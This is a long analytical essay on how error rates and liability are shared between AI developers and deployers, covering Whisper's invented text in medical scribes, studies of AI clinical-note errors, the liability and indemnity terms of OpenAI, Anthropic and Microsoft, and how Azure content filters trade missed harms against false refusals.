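Nabla sells an AI scribe, software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Its *How we built the best speech-to-text engine for medical encounters* (2023) compares Whisper with commercial services. Whisper's error rate on English medical terms was 26.7%, worse than Microsoft's Azure (21.9%) but better than Google's service (38.5%). Nabla then retrained Whisper on its own recordings, which cut the rate to 19.6% in English and from 27.2% to 13.4% in French. These scores count medical terms that the software got wrong, so a system can score well and still add a sentence that nobody said.

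Burke and Schellmann reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Associated Press, 26 October 2024) that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using Nabla's tool. Nabla said the tool had been used in 7 million visits. OpenAI said it was studying how to reduce inventions and used such findings in its updates. Nabla acknowledged the fault and said it was addressing it. Soon afterwards, Raison and Humeau gave larger figures in *How Nabla uses Whisper*, reporting more than 45,000 clinicians and 9 million encounters in two years. They added that users had never reported invented text as a significant issue, but this is reassuring only if users could notice it.

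### What Whisper invented

The best-known measurement comes from *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024). Schellmann co-wrote both this study and the Associated Press report, so the two are not independent. The study used 13,140 clips from AphasiaBank, a research archive of interviews with people who have aphasia and a control group who do not. Aphasia is a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The 437 speakers described pictures, retold fairy tales or talked about their lives. The clips averaged about ten seconds, or roughly one sentence.

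The text Whisper invented tended to change from one run to the next, and the researchers used this to find it. They ran every clip through OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. A program flagged clips whose two transcripts differed by several words and were longer than the human transcript, and people checked these. One speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". The first run added a line about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the second added one about egg wash. The method would have missed any invented text that was the same in both runs, so the count is probably low.

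The check confirmed invented text in 187 clips, or 1.4%, and in 312 individual transcripts. The rate was 1.7% for speakers with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group, and it was higher for clips with a larger share of silence. Koenecke and colleagues judged 38% of the 312 transcripts harmful. Some of these described violence, some included made-up names, relationships or illnesses, and others contained phrases a broadcaster might use, such as thanking viewers for watching.

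Whisper transcribed 13,140 clips twice, and 312 of the 26,280 transcripts, or 1.2%, contained invented text. Of these inventions, 38% were harmful, which is about 4.5 per 1,000 transcripts. Rounding the 1.2% to 1% gives about 3.8 per 1,000.

Neither figure is a rate per clinic visit. A fifteen-minute consultation is as long as 90 of these clips, and if each clip's length of speech had an independent 4.5-in-1,000 chance of producing harmful invented text, about a third of visits would contain some. That estimate is also a poor guide to clinic visits, because two-fifths of the clips came from people with aphasia, who are a tiny share of most doctors' patients. The researchers also judged harm in general rather than clinical danger, and a doctor who finds "thank you for watching" in a note will just delete it. By December 2023, OpenAI's updated version invented text for only 12 of the 187 clips.

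Clinics pose their own problems for transcription, such as the silence while a doctor examines a patient. In a 2025 study cited in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026), a later version of Whisper wrote text for 40.3% of recordings that contained no speech. The true rate per visit could therefore be well above or below the study's figure.

### Why a hospital needs a lower rate

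OpenAI judged Whisper mainly on average accuracy across many kinds of audio, and reported that it made half as many errors as more specialised models. For subtitles or a voice assistant, that accuracy outweighs the harm of an occasional invented sentence. Suppose an invented sentence costs $1 in a video's subtitles and $10,000 in a medical record. The square-root formula then gives the hospital a tolerated rate one hundredth of the subtitler's, all else equal.

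OpenAI was stricter in its advice, and Nabla in its spending. Read literally, OpenAI's advice ruled out using Whisper in any high-risk decision. That could cover a medical scribe, since the next doctor to treat the patient will rely on its record, though Nabla could reply that a scribe only records decisions. Nabla went ahead but worked to lower the error rate, an effort that Raison and Humeau put at three years, $5 million and 7,000 hours of annotated medical audio. A second model also splits each draft note into facts and searches the transcript and the patient's context for proof of each. The clinician then reviews the note.

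Nabla (2024) reran the study's 187 clips on its own model, and its reviewers found no invented text. This is limited evidence, because Koenecke and colleagues had selected those clips after an early version of Whisper failed on them, and a model with different weaknesses would make its errors on other recordings. They found no comparable inventions when they tested systems from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller suppliers on the same clips.

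The automatic fact check can also miss sentences that the speech-to-text model invents, because they appear in the transcript and the second model may accept them as proof. The original audio would expose these errors, but Nabla deleted it by default. Raison and Humeau argue that keeping full recordings would raise more ethical and privacy problems than it would solve, and they let clinicians opt in to storage for each visit if the employer's policy allows it and the patient consents. The privacy concern is real, but William Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, told Burke and Schellmann that nobody can catch the errors without the recording. Nabla in effect accepted a higher risk of undetected errors in return for a lower risk of leaked conversations.

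### What free release does to the developer's incentives

In Tsoy's model, the fee is the developer's only motive for safety work, and a downloaded model earns no fee. The software runs on the deployer's computers, so the developer cannot monitor its use or cut off a customer who ignores its advice. The European Open Source AI Index lists Whisper under the MIT licence, which provides software "as is", without any warranty. OpenAI therefore bears almost none of the loss from a wrong medical note.

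In a Verge article that Techyes (2024) republished, OpenAI said that its policies prohibited certain high-stakes uses of the paid, hosted version of the same model, but only recommended against them for the downloadable version. A company could therefore avoid the prohibition by downloading the model.

Whisper had enough users for the pooling effect in the earlier arithmetic, since people downloaded one version over 4.2 million times in a single month of 2024. But the developer bears almost none of the loss, so even a huge number of outputs gives it little reason to act.

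OpenAI kept improving Whisper, which it used in its own products. Its reputation probably mattered too, because the Associated Press report linked its name to the hospital errors. Free release widened the gap between the error rates that developer and deployer would accept, but it also made it cheaper for deployers to reach the rate they wanted, because they could retrain the model. Nabla had the money to do so. A small clinic that runs an unmodified copy gets the developer's error rate, whatever rate it would accept itself. The fault can also spread to other models. According to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026), developers trained at least two later speech models on Whisper's transcripts.

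### Error rates in newer scribes

The Whisper figures from 2023 and 2024 are out of date, and recent studies mostly count errors in the finished note. Their error rates vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises work by Asgari and colleagues, who had clinicians annotate 12,999 sentences and found that 1.47% were invented. They considered 44% of the invented sentences serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. At that 1.47% rate, a 20-sentence note has about a one-in-four chance of containing at least one invented sentence, if errors are independent.

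For *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026), Taylor, Jost and colleagues asked doctors at the University of California, Davis to rate 356 AI drafts of their own notes from the summer of 2024. The doctors found invented details in 11.5% of the drafts and omissions in 18%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could seriously harm the patient if nobody corrected it.

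Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of 565 notes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in their notes on telephone calls. In one note about chest pain, the patient's answer on allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. AI models counted the failures under strict instructions, and two clinicians who checked separate samples upheld 32 of 33 findings. The scribes had no patient records, which might have prevented invented identities and dates. Excluding those errors lowers the rate to 24.8%.

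The measured failure rate depends at least as much on the standard of review as on the product. On a sample of the notes, Fox and colleagues got failure rates from 28% to 97% by changing how strictly the reviewers judged. In a vendor's study cited in the same paper, 31% of AI notes contained invented information, compared with 20% of the notes that physicians wrote for the same visits. No two studies used the same method, so comparing them cannot show whether AI scribes have improved since 2024.

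Some buyers gave accuracy little weight. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examines how the province's purchasing agency approved 20 scribes for health-care providers to buy. In tests on two simulated consultations, nine of the 20 invented information and 12 recorded the wrong drug. Accuracy counted for 4% of a bidder's score, while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A bidder could score zero on accuracy and still win approval. England has come closer to setting a minimum safety standard, with guidance in April 2025 that directs health organisations to use only scribes registered as medical devices.

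Defenders of the Ontario programme reply that the tests date from 2024. They also argue, as the consultant Will Falk told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes.

### Whether clinicians catch the errors

The number of errors that reach the record depends heavily on that assumption. If 53 drafts in 1,000 contain a potentially serious error, as at Davis, about five reach the record uncorrected if clinicians catch nine in ten, and about 27 if they catch half. None of these studies measured the share that clinicians catch in ordinary use.

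The reviewing clinician was in the room and usually remembers the conversation, which helps in catching errors. Some errors are also obvious. A Dutch-language scribe in *Transforming Cardiology with AI* turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into *plantenzorg*, or "plant care". A plausible but false allergy is much easier to overlook. Taylor and colleagues found that doctors left 14.9% of notes entirely unedited, but this doesn't prove carelessness, because doctors had no concerns about 68% of the notes they formally assessed. The survey of British general practitioners in *Ambient AI in primary care* is more worrying. Of the 141 who used scribes, 44% found errors in 10–30% of their documentation, yet 16% corrected a tenth of it or less.

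Reviewing notes also uses up the time that scribes are meant to save. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) cites a study of 332 physicians in which a scribe saved 57 seconds per note. One extra minute of checking per note would cancel the gain. Ontario did not require doctors to confirm in the software that they had checked a note.

OpenAI now sells a product for this market, and its contract relies on the same review. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, require users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to verify its information, exercise "independent professional judgment", and not rely primarily or solely on its output when making decisions about a patient. A separate clause states that OpenAI's services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, and makes customers who use them medically responsible for complying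 with the law.

Asking the clinician to check makes sense because she can compare the note with what she heard. But she is usually accountable for what she signs anyway, so the clause adds little to her incentive and doesn't make plausible errors easier to spot. It does help OpenAI argue that the hospital should bear the loss when she misses an error, and if OpenAI bears less of the loss, it has less reason to reduce errors before they reach her. The terms apply only to OpenAI's own services, so a hospital whose scribe runs on a downloaded copy of Whisper has only the advice in the model card.

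## What the standard contracts of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft pay for

OpenAI's healthcare terms leave a clinician to verify the model's answers. The standard business terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft similarly leave the deployer to bear nearly all of the cost of a wrong or dangerous answer. If an answer infringes someone's copyright, the developer promises to pay, but only if the deployer has met a list of conditions.

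### Wrong answers and the liability cap

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that use its models through its API. Anthropic supplies outputs "as is" and does not promise that they are accurate, complete or free of errors. The customer must judge whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first, and must warn its own users to check factual statements before relying on them. A travel agency that agrees to these terms accepts that its chatbot might misstate a cancellation policy.

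OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 makes customers "solely responsible" for their use of outputs and leaves them to evaluate accuracy. Unlike Anthropic's standard terms, it warrants that the services will match their documentation in all material respects. That warranty could help a deployer whose interface stopped working as described, but it would do little for one whose customers received bad advice, because OpenAI does not guarantee that outputs are accurate and disclaims liability for them.

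Such disclaimers go back to at least 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, reviewed the main developers' terms and found no assurances about the quality, reliability or accuracy of their products. Models have since begun to act as well as write, and developers have extended the same approach to actions. The service terms that OpenAI updated on 13 November 2026 include a section on agentic features, among them one called "dots". Users are responsible for what an agent does and shares on their behalf. They must set limits, review its actions, monitor their accounts and take up any mistaken purchase with the bank or payment provider. It makes sense for deployers to answer for the accounts they let an agent use, but the clause also makes them bear the risk of the model misreading an instruction, and they can't control how often that happens.

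If the disclaimers don't bar a customer's claim, a liability cap still limits what the customer can recover. Anthropic and OpenAI both set the cap at the customer's fees for the previous 12 months, and both exclude indirect losses such as lost profits. The caps also limit what the customer owes when it is at fault. OpenAI's cap doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, while Anthropic's standard terms make no such exception beyond what the law requires. A newer version of OpenAI's agreement took effect in January 2026. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an archive page, quotes the new version's exclusion of indirect damages, which is the same, and reports the 12-month cap in a machine-written summary.

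Customers get less protection when they use beta services. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the liability cap for these services to $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less, and remove the duty to indemnify. OpenAI accepts no liability for its own beta services.

For claims from its own customers, a liability cap gives a rich developer the same incentives as Shavell's man with $30,000. Once a customer's loss exceeds the year's fees, the developer pays no more if the loss is larger. The cap also depends on the customer's bill rather than the risk, so a deployer that switches to a model at half the price and serves the same number of people halves the most it could recover.

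### Claims that the developer pays

An indemnity is a promise to defend another party against certain claims and to pay what a court awards. Anthropic gives its customers one indemnity, which covers claims that their paid use of its services, or the resulting outputs, infringes intellectual property rights. This includes claims over the data used to train the model. The liability cap does not apply to the indemnity. Anthropic runs the defence and pays the judgment or any settlement it has approved. Anthropic does not promise to cover customers' own losses, such as sales missed while a product is offline.

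OpenAI makes a similar promise about outputs, and its services agreement also exempts that promise from the cap. Both developers exclude trademark claims over the use of an output in trade, and both refuse cover to a customer who should have known its use was infringing. A customer can also lose cover because of its inputs. If a user pastes in a newspaper article and asks for a light rewrite, the deployer will probably have to bear the publisher's claim.

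Claims are excluded from OpenAI's indemnity if, among other things, the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" any relevant citation, filtering or safety features. The terms do not list which features are relevant, so a cautious deployer would leave all of them on.

OpenAI also does not cover outputs "modified, transformed, or used in combination with" products from other companies. Nearly every deployer shows outputs inside its own product, so few would be covered if the exclusion were read literally. An arbitrator would probably resist that reading because it would leave almost nothing covered, but the wording lets OpenAI argue for it. Anthropic's exclusion is narrower because it applies only to the extent that a claim arises from the combination.

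The customer gives indemnities as well. Under Anthropic's terms, it must defend Anthropic and pay the judgment when a third party's claim relates to its inputs or to a breach of the usage policy, Anthropic's rules on what customers may do with its models. A breach by one of the customer's own users counts. OpenAI asks for more, since its customers must cover any claim related to their applications or their content, and "content" includes outputs as well as inputs. In OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an earlier contract, that duty covered applications and inputs but did not mention outputs. (If the claim is that an output infringes copyright, OpenAI's service terms take precedence, so its own promise to pay should prevail.)

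Microsoft has a stricter clause for physical danger. It defines a "High-Risk Use" as one in which a failure of the service could kill or seriously injure someone, or cause physical or environmental damage. The customer must pay any damages and legal fees that Microsoft incurs from such a use, with no cap, even when the claimant accuses Microsoft of negligence.

### Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment

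Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, so companies that build on them there deal with Microsoft rather than OpenAI. In its general contract, as reproduced by Law Insider, Microsoft promises to defend customers against claims that its product infringes someone's rights, provided they have not modified the product or combined it with anything else. Its Customer Copyright Commitment extends this defence to outputs and suspends the customer's own duty to defend Microsoft against such claims.

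Microsoft attaches five conditions to the Commitment:

- The customer has not disabled, evaded or interfered with the content filters or other safety systems.
- It does not use the output in a way that it should know is likely to infringe.
- It has sufficient rights to its inputs, including any data it used to customise the model.
- The claim is not about a trademark.
- If the customer can change the product's safety settings, it has put in place every measure that Microsoft's documentation requires.

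The last condition matters most to a company building its own product. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* lists the following measures, most of which took effect in December 2023.

| Use of Azure OpenAI | What the deployer needs for cover |
|---|---|
| All uses | A standing instruction to the model not to infringe copyright, and a report on tests for copied material |
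| Writing text | The filter for protected text and the filter for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), both set to block |
| Writing code | The jailbreak filter set to block, and the filter for protected code set to block or annotate |
| Images, transcription with Whisper and other uses | Nothing further |

If the code filter only annotates, the deployer must comply with any licence the filter cites. A deployer can also make the product feel faster by letting text appear before the filter has finished checking it, but the Commitment does not cover any passage that the filter then flags as protected. These requirements do not apply to those of Microsoft's own Copilot assistants whose safety systems customers cannot change.

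A customer that asks Microsoft to defend it must show that it met every requirement. It therefore needs records of how its filters were set when the model produced the disputed text, perhaps years earlier. When Microsoft adds a new measure for an existing product, customers have six months to adopt it.

The conditions also change in places customers may not be watching. *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the licensing adviser SAMexpert, reports that customers of Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, lose cover for the output of any outside model they connect to it, unless that model runs in Azure OpenAI with the required measures. In June 2026 Microsoft removed, without announcement, the sentence in its main terms that named Copilot Studio as a covered product, though the documentation kept the cover in place. Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists no change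 to the Commitment's conditions up to mid-November, but it did not list the June removal either.

The Commitment works much like the negligence rule described earlier, with Microsoft's list of measures as the standard of care. This can change a deployer's choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose a copyright filter costs the deployer $45,000 a year in false refusals but lowers the yearly chance of a $5 million copyright claim from 1% to 0.2%. The expected yearly loss from claims then falls from $50,000 to $10,000.

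| Cover for copyright claims | Deployer's cost with the filter on | Deployer's cost with the filter off | Deployer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $55,000 | $50,000 | Off |
| Unconditional | $45,000 | $0 | Off |
| Only with the filter on | $45,000 | $50,000 | On |

Without the condition, this deployer tolerates more copying than the developer would like. The condition lowers its copying rate to what the developer's filter achieves. But with these figures, the two companies together would be $5,000 a year better off with the filter off. A deployer with cover also has little reason to do more than Microsoft requires, even where an extra precaution would be cheap.

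The contracts are less clear about what happens when a deployer loosens a filter unrelated to copyright. For example, a crime-fiction publisher might get permission to relax the violence filter through the procedures described in the next section. Microsoft's first condition refers to content filters in general, so a literal reading could mean that the publisher had disabled one and lost its copyright cover. That reading is harder to defend under OpenAI's exclusion, which mentions only relevant features.

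### One deployer and three claims

Suppose a deployer pays $200,000 a year for access to a model. The table shows who would pay under each company's terms if a $5 million claim succeeded.

| Claim for $5 million | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful advice, against the deployer | Deployer, which might recover up to $200,000 | Deployer, which might recover up to $200,000, or more after gross negligence | Deployer, with any recovery depending on its licensing agreement |
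| Copyright in an output, against the deployer | Anthropic, unless an exclusion applies | OpenAI, unless an exclusion applies | Microsoft, if the deployer met the conditions |
| Breach of the usage policy, against the developer | Deployer, without a cap | Deployer, without a cap | Deployer, without a cap, if the use was high-risk; otherwise its licensing agreement decides |

No indemnity covers a deployer sued over harmful advice. The deployer could recover money from Anthropic only by proving a breach of contract or some other wrong, and it has agreed to accept the outputs "as is". If it succeeded, it would recover at most $200,000, or 4% of the claim. Anthropic could also argue that the deployer's payment to a third party is an indirect loss, which the terms exclude. If Anthropic bore 4% of such losses and the deployer 96%, the square-root formula would put Anthropic's tolerated rate at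 about five times the deployer's, before accounting for reputation or the number of customers that one fix protects.

The victim never signed the contract, so its cap does not bind her, and she could sue the developer directly. OpenAI could then demand that the deployer pay, since the claim relates to the deployer's application. Anthropic's right to do the same is uncertain. Customers must indemnify Anthropic against claims "related to" their own or their users' inputs. Every output responds to an input, so a broad reading would cover almost any claim. A narrower reading would cover only complaints about the input itself, such as a complaint that a user had uploaded someone else's private records.

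For the copyright claim, the developer could pay 25 times the deployer's annual fee, but the parties would argue over the conditions for payment. If the deployer had turned off the text filter because it blocked too many legitimate requests, Microsoft could refuse to pay any of the $5 million. Under OpenAI's terms, the parties might dispute whether the deployer's own product counts as a combination.

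The claim over the usage policy could arise even if the deployer meant no harm. For example, someone might use the travel agency's chatbot to write fraudulent emails, and the victims might sue Anthropic. The agency must defend Anthropic and pay the full judgment, because the cap does not apply to its indemnity. But if the agency has only $1 million, Anthropic bears the remaining $4 million. So even with the indemnity, a developer with many small customers has a reason to watch for misuse itself.

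The agency might not have to pay the full amount. Anthropic's terms reduce the indemnity to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct, violation of law or breach of contract. That list does not include ordinary negligence. But a court or arbitrator might still hesitate to make a customer pay for Anthropic's negligence, because Anthropic's terms do not expressly require it, whereas Microsoft's terms do for high-risk uses. A statute can also void an indemnity, as Colorado's 2026 law does in some cases. Anthropic and OpenAI send disputes with customers to arbitration, so public rulings on these clauses may remain rare.

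### Why copyright and not bad advice

Developers may insure only copyright claims partly because they chose the training data, which a deployer usually cannot inspect. Control cannot be the whole reason, because developers also control the training that leads a model to give bad legal advice, and they insure none of that risk. Still, it fits Anthropic's exclusions well. Anthropic covers claims over its own training data but not those that arise from the customer's inputs, changes or additions. It also excludes claims over the practice of a patented invention contained in an output. Better choices of training data would do little to prevent those claims, since a model could arrive at a patented design without copying anything.

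Pressure from buyers explains the timing better. Customers had asked Microsoft whether they could use its Copilots without worrying about copyright. Microsoft announced that they could, and that it would "assume responsibility for the potential legal risks involved" (quoted in Directions on Microsoft, 2023). It had been facing a class action over its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot, since the year before. When Microsoft extended the promise to Azure OpenAI, it again cited customers' concerns about infringement. It also says it named the Commitment after copyright so that customers could use its services with confidence at a time when it expected more copyright claims. These are Microsoft's own accounts of its motives, though it had no obvious reason to mislead here.

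Sales pressure cannot be the whole explanation. The Morning Consult survey found that buyers also rate accuracy highly, yet none of the three standard contracts compensates them for inaccurate output. Either buyers have pushed less hard for this protection or developers have found it too expensive to offer.

The expense is hard to predict because the harm depends on what the deployer does with the model. An error by Whisper, for example, can do more harm in medical notes than in subtitles. The developer sells every customer the same model at the same price and often doesn't know how each will use it. The risk from copied text varies less between deployers, but it still depends partly on how they use the model, so developers attach conditions to their coverage. They could in principle do the same for advice, for example by covering a deployer only if a qualified person had reviewed each answer.

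This explanation is weakest for products the developer designed for a particular use. OpenAI knows what customers will do with its healthcare product and its version of ChatGPT for financial services, yet its service terms leave users of both to check the information and exercise their own judgment.

The companies may also offer indemnities to control the lawsuits, though they do not give this reason. A copyright case against one deployer could produce a ruling on training data that affects the developer's whole business, and an indemnity puts the developer's lawyers in charge of the defence. A case about one wrong answer usually depends on its own facts, so the developer loses less by leaving it to the deployer.

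All of these reasons probably contribute. Developers were the obvious party to ask because of the training data, buyers did ask, and developers could limit the risk with filters and exclusions. No comparable package exists yet for harmful advice, whose cost varies much more from one customer to the next.

### The case for a cap

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit their liability. If the deployer in the example had a 1% chance each year of facing a $5 million claim over advice, full cover would cost the developer an average of $50,000 a year, or a quarter of the fee. The developer would have to raise its prices, and a company that uses the model to tidy up meeting notes would then be paying for a hospital's risks and have good reason to buy elsewhere. Charging by risk would solve this, but the developer would have to find out how each customer uses the model.

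Full cover would also give the deployer less reason to be careful. Like the fully compensated victim in Shavell's example, a deployer that lost nothing from bad advice would gain little by paying someone to check it. Morgan Lewis warns that a vendor liable for every consequence of its work ends up insuring decisions it cannot control, and that the damage may appear long after delivery. The firm is mostly discussing companies that use AI to produce work for clients, but its warning applies at least as strongly to a company that only sells access to a model.

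One flaw in a model could harm thousands of customers at once, and a thousand claims of $5 million would come to $5 billion. This is a less convincing argument for limiting developers' liability, because a flaw in the training data could also lead to copyright claims against thousands of customers, and developers accept liability for those without a cap.

These arguments also don't justify a cap of exactly 12 months' fees. The figure is easy to calculate and keeps the developer's exposure in line with its income, but it is unrelated to how much harm the developer could prevent. The deployer cannot retrain the model, and a small deployer may be much less able than the developer to survive a $5 million loss. Morgan Lewis accepts that a blanket disclaimer can leave a customer with risks from a technology it never controlled, and would divide liability according to which party controlled the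 cause of the loss.

### What large customers negotiate

A customer with enough bargaining power can ask for different terms. The law firm Morgan Lewis reports that sophisticated customers increasingly seek measurable accuracy standards, testing duties, agreed points for human review and real remedies when the work falls short. Vendors avoid guaranteeing outcomes and ask for exceptions covering the customer's inputs, changes and misuse. The firm suggests leaving ordinary defects under the general liability cap, with correction as the first remedy, and setting separate or higher caps for particular risks such as infringement or data protection breaches. It says broad disclaimers remain common for standardised AI products but are under growing pressure where AI performs important business functions. This is the firm's view of its own market, and it gives no figures on how often customers get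 the terms they seek.

One negotiated contract is public. The reseller Carahsoft publishes a version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* for US government buyers, and it differs from the standard text in several ways:

- Anthropic warrants that it developed the services, and intends them to operate, in accordance with their model cards. It also promises that their overall security will not materially decrease.
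- The limits on liability do not apply to personal injury or death resulting from Anthropic's gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or to fraud.
- Federal agencies subject to the Anti-Deficiency Act, which restricts spending beyond what Congress has approved, do not have to indemnify Anthropic.
- A change to the usage policy generally waits until the agency's next order.

The agencies are exempt from the indemnity because of a statute that binds them, so a private company could not expect the same concession. The exception for injury could be valuable, but an agency would have to prove gross negligence, which takes much more than showing that the model gave a wrong answer. The warranty could help if a model behaved very differently from its card. But if the card reports a certain error rate, a model that makes errors at that rate is operating as described, which would weaken a claim under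 the warranty.

Even the US government got no more protection against ordinary bad advice from a model than other customers did. Anthropic still supplies outputs "as is", limits its indemnity to intellectual property claims and sets the general liability cap at 12 months' fees.

If the deployer in the example negotiated a higher cap of $2 million for harmful advice, the most Anthropic could have to pay would rise from 4% to 40% of the $5 million claim. Under the square-root formula, Anthropic's tolerated rate would then be about 1.2 times the deployer's, instead of five times. The deployer would also need an enforceable promise, such as an agreed standard of accuracy, because without grounds for a claim it could not collect anything under the higher cap.

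## Content filters that deployers can adjust, and vetted access

Few deployers have the bargaining power to change a developer's contract, but many can change how strict the developer's safety filter is. Every Azure customer can do so within limits that Microsoft sets. Microsoft did not train the OpenAI models it sells on Azure, but it acts as the developer in this case because it supplies the models and runs the filter.

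### How the Azure filter works

The filter is a set of classifiers that runs alongside the model. It rates both the user's prompt and the model's answer as safe, low, medium or high in four categories: hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. If a rating reaches the threshold for its category, the filter blocks the text and the deployer's software receives an error. By default, Microsoft sets all four thresholds at medium for both prompts and answers.

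Small differences in wording can change the rating. Under Microsoft's published definitions, a request for advice from someone with thoughts of self-harm after a friend's suicide rates low, while a wish to commit suicide rates medium. "Personal experiences" of self-harm appear in the definitions of both levels. A violent scene in a novel rates low if it doesn't glorify the violence, but a reference to the Holocaust can rate medium even if it endorses nothing. The default setting could therefore block part of a history lesson, although Microsoft also lists education and history among the contexts in which violent terms are safe.

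| Threshold | What the filter blocks | Who can choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Text rated low, medium or high | Every customer |
| Medium (default) | Text rated medium or high | Every customer |
| High | Only text rated high | Every customer |
| Off | Nothing | Customers with Microsoft's approval |

These settings have barely changed since 2024. The default was already medium that year, according to Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, and customers needed approval to turn a filter off or have it label text without blocking it. Only "managed" customers could apply, and Microsoft was not accepting new managed customers. Microsoft now considers requests from customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme.

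The larger change is that the filter now covers agents. In a preview version, Microsoft can also scan what an agent sends to an outside tool and what the tool returns. But an agent's settings completely replace those of the model it runs on. If a travel agency sets a strict filter on its model and then builds an agent whose settings omit tool calls, it could unintentionally leave those calls unscanned.

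Microsoft's guide, as of mid-2026, could also mislead a careful deployer. It labels the low threshold "least restrictive" and the high one "most restrictive", but by its own description a low threshold blocks the most text. The 2024 guide labelled them correctly. A school that relied on the newer labels and chose the "most restrictive" option would get the loosest setting available without approval.

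### Why one default cannot suit a tutor and a clinic

Suppose, using invented figures, that a deployer receives 100,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful. A strict filter setting misses 5 of the harmful requests but blocks 2,000 legitimate ones. A lenient setting misses 30 harmful requests but blocks only 100 legitimate ones. About 95% of the requests that the strict setting blocks are legitimate, because harmful requests are so rare.

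Suppose each missed harm costs $2,000 for both a children's maths tutor and a trauma clinic, but a false refusal costs them different amounts. A child whose question the filter blocks will usually rephrase it, so the tutor puts the cost at $1. A patient who has just described an assault and receives an error message may stop talking, and a staff member will have to call, so the clinic puts the cost at $100.

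| Setting | Harms missed | False refusals | Tutor's cost | Clinic's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5 | 2,000 | $12,000 | $210,000 |
| Lenient | 30 | 100 | $60,100 | $70,000 |

The strict setting prevents 25 more harms but causes 1,900 more false refusals, or 76 for each additional harm prevented. It is worth choosing only if a missed harm costs more than 76 times as much as a false refusal. A missed harm costs 2,000 times as much as a false refusal for the tutor and 20 times as much for the clinic. The clinic would prefer the strict setting only if a missed harm cost it more than $7,600.

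If a developer must give all its customers the same setting, the cheaper choice depends on the mix of customers. With one tutor and one clinic, the lenient setting would cost $130,100 and the strict one $222,000, while letting each customer choose would cost $82,000. With nine tutors and one clinic, the strict setting would be cheaper, at $318,000 against $610,900.

The example probably understates the clinic's problem because it uses the same error rates for both deployers. Patients at a trauma clinic often write about violence and self-harm, so a strict filter would block a far larger share of their legitimate messages than of a child's questions about fractions.

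Deployers can reduce the trade-off by using different settings for different text. Azure has separate thresholds for prompts and answers, so the clinic could let patients write freely while filtering the model's answers more strictly. Microsoft also lets a deployer choose a filter configuration for each request that doesn't include images, so a company that serves both schoolchildren and therapists can use different settings for each group.

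### Where Microsoft limits the choice

Every customer can set the filter to its strictest level, so the tutor can have its strict setting without approval. Microsoft rates detailed descriptions of rape and violent sexual abuse as high severity, so the filter may block a survivor's account of abuse even at the loosest setting open to every customer. The clinic needs approval to loosen the filter further.

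There is a reasonable case for treating requests for stricter filters differently from requests for looser ones. A filter that is too strict mostly hurts the deployer, by turning away its customers, while one that is too loose may hurt people who cannot recover their losses from the deployer, and may damage Microsoft's reputation. The deployer's own losses are therefore a better guide to its choice when it wants more blocking than when it wants less.

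Even approved deployers must follow the content rules in Microsoft's code of conduct, which apply "regardless of content filter settings". The crime-fiction publisher in the previous section can raise its violence threshold to high without permission, but the code prohibits content that describes "graphic violence or gore" and makes no exception for novels. Microsoft may well tolerate crime fiction in practice, but the publisher would be relying on that tolerance. A deployer that loosens certain filters may also lose its copyright cover.

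Small companies may struggle to get approval at all. Bell (2026), in *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum, describes a startup that has to process sensitive material. The startup was using the least restrictive setting available without approval, but the filter still blocked a prompt in which Bell could find nothing of high severity. Removing every phrase that might be misread made no difference. Microsoft refused the startup's request for modified filters, giving the reason as "Unmanaged", and said it was not accepting applications for managed status. Only Bell's account is public, and nobody else has seen the prompt. Still, the reason Microsoft gave concerned the startup's status as a customer rather than the risk of its product.

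Elhanafy (2025) described a related problem in *Handling or Disabling Content Filters for Medical Use Case in Agents Service*. The developer was building a medical agent that had to recognise signs of self-harm and call custom response tools. Even with the self-harm filter at its least restrictive setting, some runs stopped before finishing, and in others the agent did not call the tools as instructed. The filter could explain the unfinished runs, but the model itself may have caused the missed tool calls. Someone on the forum recommended screening each message with a separate classifier first and sending worrying ones straight to the response tool.

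### How often filters block legitimate work

Complaints like these show that false refusals happen in professional work, but not how often. Microsoft doesn't give an error rate in its guides to the filter. It lists eight languages in which it trained and tested the text classifiers, and warns that false positives may vary in others. A clinic needs to know how often a commercial filter will stop its patients' messages, and it can't learn that from the refusal rates that Al Hasan and Biswas measured, which cover models' own refusals of general borderline prompts.

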